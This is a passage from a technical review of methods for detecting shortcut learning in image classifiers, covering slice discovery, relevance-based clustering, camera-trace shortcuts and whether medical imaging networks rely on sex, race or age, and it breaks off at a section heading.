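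Using several captioning models helps in some cases. All five that Kim and colleagues tried produced "man" for blond faces and "forest" for waterbirds, but only one produced "lake" for landbirds. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change the average accuracy of a slice. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but a consistent mistake could give a real slice the wrong name. If the tagging model tagged every dim photograph as "cluttered", a developer might collect pictures of tidy rooms when the classifier needed better-lit ones.

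A captioning model also can't describe what it doesn't detect. Kim and colleagues expect captions to be uninformative for medical and satellite images, because captioning models learn mostly from web pictures. LADDER partly avoids this problem by using radiology reports and image-text models trained on medical data. It can also read an image's metadata, including the setting that determines whether low pixel values appear black or white, which could reveal a cue like the inverted X-rays at Mount Sinai. But LADDER can't retrieve the scanner or hospital from the text if nobody recorded it.

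### Do people draw the right conclusions from a slice?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether slices help people form correct hypotheses. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and showed slices of its results to 15 computer science students. Each slice contained 20 images and came from Domino, from another clustering method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of errors. The students saw no automatic descriptions. For each slice, they described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly.

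The researchers then used CLIP to find images that fitted each description, checked up to 40 of them by hand and measured the network's accuracy. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
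| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and a developer who acted on one could waste effort collecting the wrong images.

Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms select for errors. A user shown 20 missed stop signs in snow could conclude that the network fails on snowy stop signs, without seeing the hundreds of others it may have recognised.

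The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and all different for 30%. A single automatic caption would hide this ambiguity.

Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let users test a hypothesis immediately, preferably with images that might contradict it. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents such a tool for object detectors. It describes clusters of errors automatically, and an expert can also type in a suspected problem and see how well the detector does on matching images.

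### Testing a name by changing the image

Checking new labelled images can confirm that a classifier does badly on a group, but it can't show why. So even the correct hypotheses in the user study may not have identified a shortcut.

Generated images allow a more direct test. Jain and colleagues found that a network trained on part of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had trouble with white cats on grass. They used an image generator to produce pictures further along the hard or easy direction for each class. The network did worst on the hard pictures and best on the easy ones. This is evidence that the direction tracks the network's errors, but the generator may have changed the cat, the grass and the lighting together. The generator also used the same CLIP space as the direction, so a flaw in that space could affect both the pictures and the direction.

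Editing a single feature gives clearer evidence, as when Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches into skin images. In a related test on multimodal language models, Hosseini and colleagues removed the parts of the encoded image that covered the target object. The models still often reported the object, which suggests that the surroundings were enough to produce that answer. But the remaining parts may still have carried information about the object if the encoder had already mixed information between neighbouring parts of the image.

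## How can a shortcut be found when no list of concepts contains it?

A vision-language model can name a cue only if it can detect it, and searching a classifier's errors won't reveal a cue that causes no errors in the available data. Other methods avoid both problems by examining how the classifier reaches its predictions, whether right or wrong. They look for images or units that stand out, and a person then works out what these have in common. For example, if a network recognises most melanomas by the lesion but some by a ruler, the evidence behind its predictions should differ between the two groups.

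Pahde and colleagues point out that an unusual case may reflect a medically valid rule that the network rarely uses rather than a shortcut, so an expert has to judge each one.

### Grouping images by the evidence behind them

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced a method of this kind called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It groups relevance maps, which they compute with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the class score f(x) among the pixels p so that the shares add up to the score:

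sum over pixels p of R(p) = f(x)

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit j passes its relevance R(j) to the units i in the layer below, in proportion to their contributions z(i, j) to its activation:

R(i) = sum over units j of R(j) · z(i, j) / [sum over units k of z(k, j)]

If a unit has a relevance of 6, and the two units below it contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2.

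SpRAy computes such a map for every image of a class and shrinks the maps to one small size. It then applies spectral clustering, which links similar maps and divides them into groups with many links within groups and few between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links indicate the number of groups. Each completely separate group would give an eigenvalue of zero. In practice, a large jump between successive eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups. A person then looks at the images in each group.

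Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, with an older type of classifier, not a neural network. SpRAy found four ways the classifier recognised horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on a source tag in the corner of the photograph, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task was almost unaffected when the tag was missing.

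The aeroplane class offers better evidence that SpRAy can find something new than the most famous example, the horse tag, which the researchers had already seen in individual relevance maps. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy revealed that the network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

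Two relevance maps look alike only if the evidence is in a similar place, so this version of SpRAy can find a tag that is always in the same corner but not a ruler that can lie anywhere. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) therefore applied SpRAy to hidden layers. LRP assigns relevance to every unit as it works back to the pixels, so a list of unit relevances can describe each prediction. If some units respond to rulers in any position, the images whose predictions rely on those units will form a group.

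A large dataset can produce too many groups to inspect. Anders and colleagues rank the classes by how well a linear boundary separates the groups within each class, so that a person can inspect the clearest splits first. The ranking doesn't distinguish shortcuts from harmless splits, such as one between front and side views of a car.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which also use the relevances of hidden units. PCX fits a mixture model to the relevance lists of one class and treats the centre of each group as a prototype, a typical way of arriving at that class. For each prototype, the user sees representative images and the most relevant units, with example images for each unit. PCX covers both common and unusual ways of reaching a prediction, which is useful if the model routinely uses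 a shortcut.

### Comparing units instead of images

The relevances of a hidden layer form a table with one row per image and one column per unit. SpRAy compares the rows. Pahde and colleagues also compare the columns, to find units that the network uses differently from the others:

distance(i, j) = 1 − (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖)

where rᵢ lists the relevance of unit i for every image. Two units are close if they matter for the same images. An algorithm turns the distances into a two-dimensional map, on which a person or an anomaly detector looks for isolated units. The method assumes that the network has many redundant units, because otherwise every unit would look isolated.

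DORA (data-agnostic representation analysis) compares units by what they respond to rather than by how the network uses them. For each unit, it generates an artificial input that activates that unit as strongly as possible and lists how strongly the other units respond. It then maps the units by how similar their lists are. DORA needs no dataset, so an auditor can use it without access to the training images. But a unit that is isolated on the map may have little influence on predictions.

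### What the methods found in medical data

Pahde and colleagues tested these methods on skin images from ISIC, endoscopy images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays from CheXpert and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical signals. Some artifacts were already present, such as rulers, the insertion tube of the endoscope, and pacemakers in patients with an enlarged heart. The researchers added others to a single class in each dataset:

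- a black circle, like the view through a microscope, in 20% of melanoma images
- a timestamp in 10% of endoscopy images showing disease
- extra brightness in 10% of X-rays showing an enlarged heart
- a constant signal in the first second of one ECG lead, in 50% of recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle

The networks learned to use the added artifacts. When every test image had the black circle, for example, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 87% to 28%. The ECG network's accuracy barely changed, but its false-positive rate for the affected class rose from 0% to 43%.

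The table shows what each method found. "Group" means the affected images or units were close together but did not stand out from the rest.

| Cue | SpRAy on hidden layers | Clustering units by relevance | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Outlier | Outlier | Not reported |
| Black circle | Outlier | Outlier | Found |
| Insertion tube | Group | Group | Found |
| Timestamp | Outlier | Group | Found |
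| Pacemaker | Outlier | Outlier | Not clearly found |
| Brightness | Outlier | Missed | Found |
| ECG signal | Group | Outlier | Found |

No single method clearly revealed every shortcut. SpRAy found the black circle when applied to input heatmaps, but the images with rulers were scattered across its map. Those images formed a group only when SpRAy used a hidden layer. DORA also found units that respond to rulers and white hair.

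The brightness shift was difficult to spot for a different reason. No units stood out, and even when the researchers used PCX to select units that mattered for the brightened X-rays, the example images for those units did not make the brightness obvious. A person can recognise a pacemaker in a handful of examples, but a brightness shift is harder to see because X-rays vary in brightness anyway. The shift was easier to notice in groups of affected images.

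The ECG result exposes a weakness in searching for outliers. Half of the affected class had the artificial signal, so relying on it was normal for that class, and the recordings did not stand out. PCX found a prototype for the signal that covered exactly half of the test recordings. The more often a network uses a shortcut, the less unusual the shortcut looks, so an auditor should inspect the largest groups as well as the strangest ones. (SpRAy can also fail at the other extreme, when very few images have the cue.)

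Transformers were harder to examine. Their last-layer units can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a large activation doesn't simply mean that a concept is present. SpRAy and PCX still found the brightness shift in a transformer, but clustering its units did not. On the endoscopy images, the prototypes PCX found differed only in medically valid features, even though adding the timestamp to every image cut that transformer's accuracy from 93% to 42%.

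The methods also found cues that the researchers had not added, including a bluish tint in melanoma images and red skin around harmless moles. The relevance scores suggest that these cues contributed to predictions, but Pahde and colleagues did not test this by altering the cues in the images.

Pahde and colleagues conclude that at least one method detected each artifact they considered. But they knew what they were looking for, and they did not report how many harmless groups a person would have had to inspect before finding the artifacts. Their results show that the artifacts leave detectable patterns, but do not establish whether an unsuspecting user would recognise them. Other researchers have tested this in user studies.

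Once someone has recognised a cue in a few images, a CAV fitted to those images can help find the others that contain it. When Pahde and colleagues ranked unseen X-rays with a CAV for pacemakers, the AUC was 0.70 in an early layer of one network and 0.98 in a later one. CAVs generally worked better than the best single unit. The highest-ranked images also included rulers and pacemakers that the original annotators had missed.

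A CAV can also locate the cue within an image, but what the network responds to may differ from what a person would identify as the cue. When the cue was a black circle, the networks responded only to its edge, so the computed masks left out most of the circle.

### Correcting a shortcut that nobody has identified

Some methods skip the human inspection. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features that lead a network to give the same answer for images of different classes. If a network labels both a waterbird and a landbird over a lake as "waterbird", the features the two images share may encode the water.

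ShortcutProbe looks for these features in the list of numbers v that the network passes to its last layer. It learns a matrix A with K columns, which define a small subspace, and projects v onto that subspace:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ v

The training chooses A so that the last layer h still predicts the class y from s alone, both for images of class y and for images that the network mistakes for y:

minimise over A: average of [loss(h(s), y) + η · ‖s − v‖²]

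The second term keeps s close to the original features, and η sets its weight. K has to be small because if the subspace included every direction, s would equal v, and the "shortcut" would be everything the network encodes about the image.

ShortcutProbe then retrains only the last layer:

minimise over h: λ · (loss on v) / (loss on s)

where both losses now use the true labels and λ is a constant. The ratio is small when the network predicts well from all the features but badly from the supposed shortcut alone.

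Zheng and colleagues used half of each validation set for this, without group labels. They compared the method with the deep feature reweighting of Kirichenko and colleagues, which they ran with class labels instead of group labels. They treated race and gender as the spurious features in CheXpert. The other two additions, MultiNLI and CivilComments, are text datasets. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is negation. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

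| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, ShortcutProbe | Average, standard training | Average, ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 79.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% | 92.2% | 88.5% |

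ShortcutProbe had the best worst-group accuracy on every dataset, but retraining the last layer on held-out data also gave most of the improvement. On Waterbirds, reweighting accounts for 10.0 of the 10.5 points gained. ShortcutProbe's own contribution is clearest on CelebA.

The subspace also may not represent a shortcut. Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned subspace with a random one and found that the method still helped, though leaving out the shortcut term gave the worst results. They note that the best value of K on CheXpert was six, the number of combinations of race and gender in the data. This could be a coincidence, since nothing links each column of A to one of those combinations. A landbird may also be mistaken for a waterbird because it has a similar beak, in which case the shared feature is a core feature rather than a shortcut. ShortcutProbe doesn't show developers what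 it found, so they can't easily detect this error.

The method also depends on the network making mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues used the Waterbirds training images instead of held-out ones, the improvement was minimal because the network already classified most of the training images correctly.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) cites recent work by Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, who developed another unsupervised method for detecting and mitigating shortcuts in transformers.

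### Traces of the camera and the image file

A person inspecting a group of images can only recognise visible cues. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies mostly invisible cues, the traces that a camera, JPEG compression or resizing leaves in the pixels. It tests vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for other tasks.

The first test is whether a linear classifier can predict a camera or processing setting from an encoder's features. This shows only that the features contain information about the setting, so a second test measures how much that information affects recognition. Suppose the encoder has to recognise a compressed picture of a dog by finding similar pictures in a reference set. In one version, the dogs in the reference set have the same compression as the test picture, and all other pictures have a different one. In the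 other, the dogs have a different compression from the test picture, and all other pictures have the same one. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the distraction score, which would be zero if compression had no effect on the encoder's features.

These traces can become shortcuts because people photograph and process different subjects in different ways. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million captioned web images that still had their camera settings. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between birds and kitchens. The link between class and JPEG settings was weak in ImageNet, with a Cramér's V of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the traces, but the two datasets differ in many other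 ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the stronger correlation caused the greater sensitivity.

Stojnić and colleagues provided better evidence with a controlled experiment. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varied the share of images that used their class's setting. As the correlation became stronger, the networks' features contained more information about compression, and compression interfered more with their predictions. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on images that kept the link between class and compression, as expected from a shortcut. The features also contained more information about resizing and camera make, although the researchers had not changed how these related to the classes. This suggests that the networks became more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

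In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, compression was easiest to read in the middle layers and harder in later ones, but in a network trained with a strong correlation, it became even easier to read in the later layers.

Among widely used encoders, those trained on images and captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP, were especially sensitive to the traces, as was a ConvNeXt trained on class labels. The self-supervised DINO family was less sensitive but still affected. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this is because DINO doesn't learn from labels or captions, so a correlation between the traces and the subject helps it less. DINOv2's training also includes random changes to colour and sharpness, which may destroy some of the traces.

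The researchers tried two corrections. One adds random blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale during training. The other leaves a trained encoder unchanged and adds a linear layer after it. They train a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and train the layer to make that prediction fail while keeping its output close to the original features. Bissoto and colleagues used similar adversarial training to hide artifacts in skin images. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, with distraction in percentage points.

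| Correction | JPEG setting read correctly | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Random changes in training | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

Together, the corrections nearly eliminated the distraction from JPEG compression but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The JPEG setting could still be decoded more often than the roughly 17% expected from guessing among the six settings. The added layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced the distraction from resizing and camera type. Correcting one known trace may therefore give some protection against traces that nobody has listed. Stojnić and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier research in which correcting one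 shortcut made networks rely more on others.

Random changes in training also raised accuracy on unusual test sets, for example from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. This gain may have little to do with camera traces, because training partly on greyscale images could itself make a network better at recognising sketches. The added layer helped ready-made encoders in many cases, especially the most sensitive ones, but it sometimes made DINOv2 worse. However, networks that were more sensitive to camera traces were better at detecting AI-generated images.

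### When a cue has neither a name nor a visible pattern

*Invisible Shortcuts* works without a visible cue, but it starts from a list of camera and processing settings. If a hospital has recorded the scanner for each image, an auditor can use the scanner as a label in the same way. Steinmann and colleagues sort detection methods by whether they measure performance, perturb the input, use explanations or analyse causes. Explanations help little when a person can't see the cue, but performance tests and perturbations still work. An auditor can recompress or resize an image and check whether the prediction changes, or test the classifier on data from a hospital that supplied no training data, as Howard and colleagues did with tissue slides.

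If nobody recorded where the images came from, the auditor can still test the classifier on new data from a different source, but a drop in accuracy wouldn't identify the cue. The auditor can also measure how much of a layer the known concepts don't explain, although the remainder may contain core features as well as spurious ones. The auditor could still retrain the classifier with a method such as ShortcutProbe, but couldn't build a test set that changes only the cue without knowing what the cue is.

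## Does a classifier use sex, race or age, or only encode them?

Hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex, and sometimes race, so an auditor can test whether a classifier encodes these attributes even if nobody can see them in the image. Classifiers often do encode them, but it is harder to tell whether a classifier also relies on them, and whether relying on them is a mistake.

Kim and colleagues ran early tests of this kind when they introduced the TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which a small step toward a concept raises the class score. They tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used ImageNet networks. For each concept, they fitted a CAV that separated example images of the concept from images of related concepts, such as one racial group from three others. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the concept for one racial group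 was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball". The influence of race grew in layers closer to the output. Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks were sensitive to gender and race even though they had not been trained on those categories.

However, a step along a CAV may change more than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues fitted a CAV to ImageNet pictures for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits executives wear. Pictures of women may also differ from pictures of men in clothing or setting, so the result for "apron" could be partly due to kitchens in the pictures. Repeating the test with new random images doesn't solve this, because a trait shared by all the concept's examples will affect the score every time.

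### Reading race from an X-ray

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't reliably do. The table shows how well different sources of information identified patients who described themselves as Black.

| Source of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, network trained to predict race | 0.95–0.99 |
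| The same, on X-rays from other hospitals | 0.96–0.98 |
| Features of a network trained to detect disease | 0.86 |
| Recorded diseases alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. For chest X-rays, they could do so from every region of the image. In the third row, which matters most for an audit, Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained only to detect disease and fitted a new last layer that predicted race from its features. They worry that a network could use race to misclassify Black patients, and that a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to notice. They stress that the ability to predict race is not itself the problem.

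A network can encode race even if it has learned only to recognize disease. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that race will be decodable from purely medical features if those features differ between groups. Suppose a layer records only whether a patient has a certain disease, which affects 30% of one group and 10% of another. That information predicts the patient's group with an AUC of 0.60. Banerjee and colleagues found a value close to this for recorded diseases, so those diseases can't explain the AUC of 0.86 on their own, although differences in severity might also contribute.

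Newer networks also encode these attributes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested three large pre-trained networks on CheXpert and reported AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. How strongly a network encoded a patient's demographics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to leakage of private data. This result concerns privacy rather than diagnosis, but it is another case in which the strength of encoding did not reliably indicate harm.

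### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Shortcut testing changes how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checks whether the fairness of its errors changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed it on the NIH chest X-rays in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Their network used the same internal features for two outputs, one that detected effusion (fluid around the lungs) and one that predicted age. They multiplied the training signal from the age output by a factor before it reached the shared features. A positive factor pushes the features to encode age more strongly, while a negative factor pushes them to encode it less. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors, which gave them 125 networks to compare.

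To measure how well each network encoded age, Brown and colleagues froze its features and trained a linear model to predict age from them. The average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average age. For ordinary effusion networks, it was 11.9 years.

To measure fairness, they fitted one curve to show how the true-positive rate changes with age and another for the false-positive rate, and averaged the steepness of the two. If the average is s, performance changes over an age difference of Δa years by a factor of roughly

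e^(s · Δa)

so a value of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of life.

If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it less should be fairer. Networks with a larger error in predicting age should then have a smaller s, a negative correlation. Brown and colleagues tested this on the original data and on two subsets, one with a larger age gap between patients with and without effusion and one with almost no gap. They also tested a skin classifier on acne.

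| Task and training data | Age gap between the classes | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, larger gap | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | About 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The effusion results follow the expected pattern and show why measuring the encoding is not enough. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, predicting it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and 47% after training on the data with the larger gap.

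The acne classifier encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. They suggest other causes for the lower sensitivity, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels. However, the correlation for acne is not much weaker than the one for effusion in the original data, which they count as a shortcut, so the acne result doesn't rule out a weak shortcut.

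The test also found a shortcut involving race. Among networks that detected an enlarged heart in CheXpert images, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair in their errors (a correlation of 0.469). Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

Brown and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean any effect of an attribute that makes errors less fair without considerably improving performance, so a positive result doesn't mean that age is medically irrelevant. The result applies to a way of training networks rather than to one finished network, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect. It is unreliable if the factors barely change the encoding, or if some groups are too small for their error rates to be measured well.

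### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues introduced in 2026, works on a trained network. It is meant to fix a weakness of the linear probe, a linear model that predicts one concept from a layer's activations. A probe tests each concept separately, so if a network relies on sex, income may also score highly just because men and women in the data have different incomes. ICON analyzes all the concepts together, along with the outcome the network predicts.

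It starts with two tables that have one row per image. H holds the activations of a layer, and C holds the concepts and the outcome. The first step, partial least squares, looks for a weighted mix of units, u, and a weighted mix of concepts, v, that vary together as much as possible:

maximise over u and v: covariance(H · u, C · v), with u and v of length 1

ICON subtracts the part explained by this pair from both tables, then searches for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

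The second step divides the variance that each pair explains among the original concepts. ICON ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in v and adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the higher-ranked ones have not already explained. Suppose sex alone explains 30% of the variance and income alone explains 10%, but together they explain only 31%. If sex has the larger weight, it gets 30% and income gets 1%. The remaining 69% is unexplained. For every layer,

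sum of the concepts' shares + outcome's share + unexplained share = 1

In this example, sex and income overlap by 9 points, and the data can't show which of them the network uses. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that giving the overlap to the stronger concept is a convention, which they chose to reduce false alarms. This convention could hide a real shortcut if a correlated concept has a larger weight.

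The unexplained share could come from a missing concept or from one that the layer encodes non-linearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. At a network's output, the unexplained share can also include ordinary prediction error. In a network that estimated people's age from brain scans, actual age explained about 77% of the variance in the predictions, and about 22% remained unexplained. Some of that 22% may be random error, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden shortcut.

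### How well ICON separates the two

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images, where they could change each concept and measure how much a layer responded. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images. The error below is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so it ranges from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement).

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
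|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's advantage came mostly from ignoring concepts that only correlated with the real ones. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes' importance scores for such concepts grew 8 to 12 times, while ICON's hardly changed. The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true values are shares of variance and the scores from probes and CAVs are not. Also, 13 of the 15 concepts that affected the images had no effect on the outcome, but still counted as important if a layer responded to them. A low error in a hidden layer therefore shows that ICON measures well what the layer encodes, which is not quite the same as what the classifier relies on.

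To find evidence that a classifier relies on a concept, Rane and colleagues track the concept's share of the explained variance from layer to layer. They trained skin-lesion classifiers on ISIC images, adding a black microscope rim to a different fraction of the melanomas for each classifier, from 0% to 90%. On test images with the rim, the classifier trained without it and the one trained with it on 40% of the melanomas both encoded the rim in their early layers. The rim faded in the later layers of the first classifier but remained up to the output of the second. At the output, the rim's share of the explained variance rose from about 0% to 43% across the classifiers as more of the training melanomas had the rim.

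Rane and colleagues also tested for false alarms, using the classifier trained on images without the rim. As they made the rim correlate more strongly with melanoma in the test images, ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's score rose to as much as 12% of its total across all concepts.

They then examined a network that identified binge drinkers among middle-aged and older people from brain scans. It was right 60.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. ICON found that sex explained more of the output than any other concept, and that binge drinking explained almost nothing more after accounting for sex. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it also gave weight to body mass index and other health measures.

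A calculation supports ICON's result. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of about 0.23. If half the participants were men and half were binge drinkers, a rule based only on sex would be right 61.5% of the time, about as often as the network was. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subset in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may account for part of the drop, but the network's original success probably came mostly from using sex.

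In the brain-age network, by contrast, the probe ranked employment status first among the concepts other than age, presumably because older people are more likely to be retired. But ICON gave it a share of almost zero, and a statistical test found no significant link between employment and the network's predictions once age and the other concepts were held constant.

### Changing the activations

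ICON only observes a network, so Rane and colleagues recommend checking its results with other tests. One option is to change how the network represents a concept internally. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (ICML 2026) does this for visual shortcuts in general. The researchers used automated concept discovery to find candidate shortcuts in a network trained on biased data, then looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the bias. The patterns were still separable in the second network, so it encoded them too. Weakening the image regions that carried the shortcut changed how much the predictions relied on it.

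A negative result from such an intervention is harder to interpret. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran each image through a classifier with and without a cue, such as the background behind a bird. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it. They then measured how much of the cue's effect on the class score disappeared:

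W = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score without the cue)

A W of 1 means the swap removed the whole effect. In later layers, W dropped toward zero because information about the cue had spread to other locations. An auditor who changed only the original location in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the cue. Race would be even harder to test this way, since networks can detect it from every part of a chest X-ray. An auditor would have to erase it from the whole layer.

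The choice of test also depends on what the auditor has access to.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations and attribute labels | The attribute is decodable from the layer |
| TCAV | Activations, gradients and example images | The class score responds to whatever sets the examples apart |
| Shortcut testing | The training data and many training runs | Networks trained this way make less fair errors when they encode the attribute more strongly |
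| ICON | A few hundred images labelled for every concept | The attribute explains variance that stronger concepts do not |
| Swapping activations | Matched images with and without the cue | The cue changes this network's predictions |

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't run shortcut testing, because it doesn't have the training data. If the supplier gives access to the activations, the hospital could use ICON to select attributes the classifier might be using, and then compare the classifier's error rates on patient groups in which each attribute is unrelated to the disease.

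### When the attribute carries medical information

Even clear evidence that a classifier relies on an attribute doesn't settle whether it should. Sex, for example, is a causal factor in breast cancer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, argue that a classifier's reliance on such an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect. It is less clear how much a classifier should rely on race, because race may affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty, and that link can vary between places.

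Hiding the attribute completely can also make a classifier less accurate for some patients. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* shows that if a layer's features have the same distribution in every group, the classifier must flag the same share of each group. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 1,000 people in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. A classifier that flags 150 people in each must wrongly flag at least 50 in the first group and miss at least 50 cases in the second. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) adds that a network may need to use the attribute to make the groups look alike. It concludes that hiding demographics is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

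To test how well corrections carry over to other hospitals, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, some of them with methods that reduce shortcuts. They measured how much the rate of the more harmful type of error, such as a missed disease, differed between groups. Within a given task, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. Brown and colleagues also found a link between encoding and fairness among networks trained on the same biased data, although encoding was a poor guide to fairness when they compared networks trained on different data.

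On new patients from Boston, several methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of overall performance, but results were inconsistent elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute that Yang and colleagues examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on data from other hospitals. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness at other hospitals. In a separate example, a network trained on CheXpert misclassified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men.

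Yet choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps between groups, on average over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, than choosing the one that had been fairest in Boston. A probe can therefore help a developer choose between networks for the same task, even though it can't show that any of them relies on the attribute. Because an average doesn't guarantee a fair result at any particular hospital, each hospital still has to measure error rates by group on its own patients.

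## Do explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect?

A developer who suspects that a network relies on hospital tags can check with a relevance map or a TCAV score. Discovering a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder, because the explanation must contain some trace of the cue, and a person must notice the trace and realise that it shouldn't be there. Searching for unusual predictions reduces how much a person has to inspect, but Pahde and colleagues point out that someone still has to judge the results.

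In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a cue they had chosen, checked whether explanations revealed it, and then asked people to judge the networks.

### Planting a shortcut

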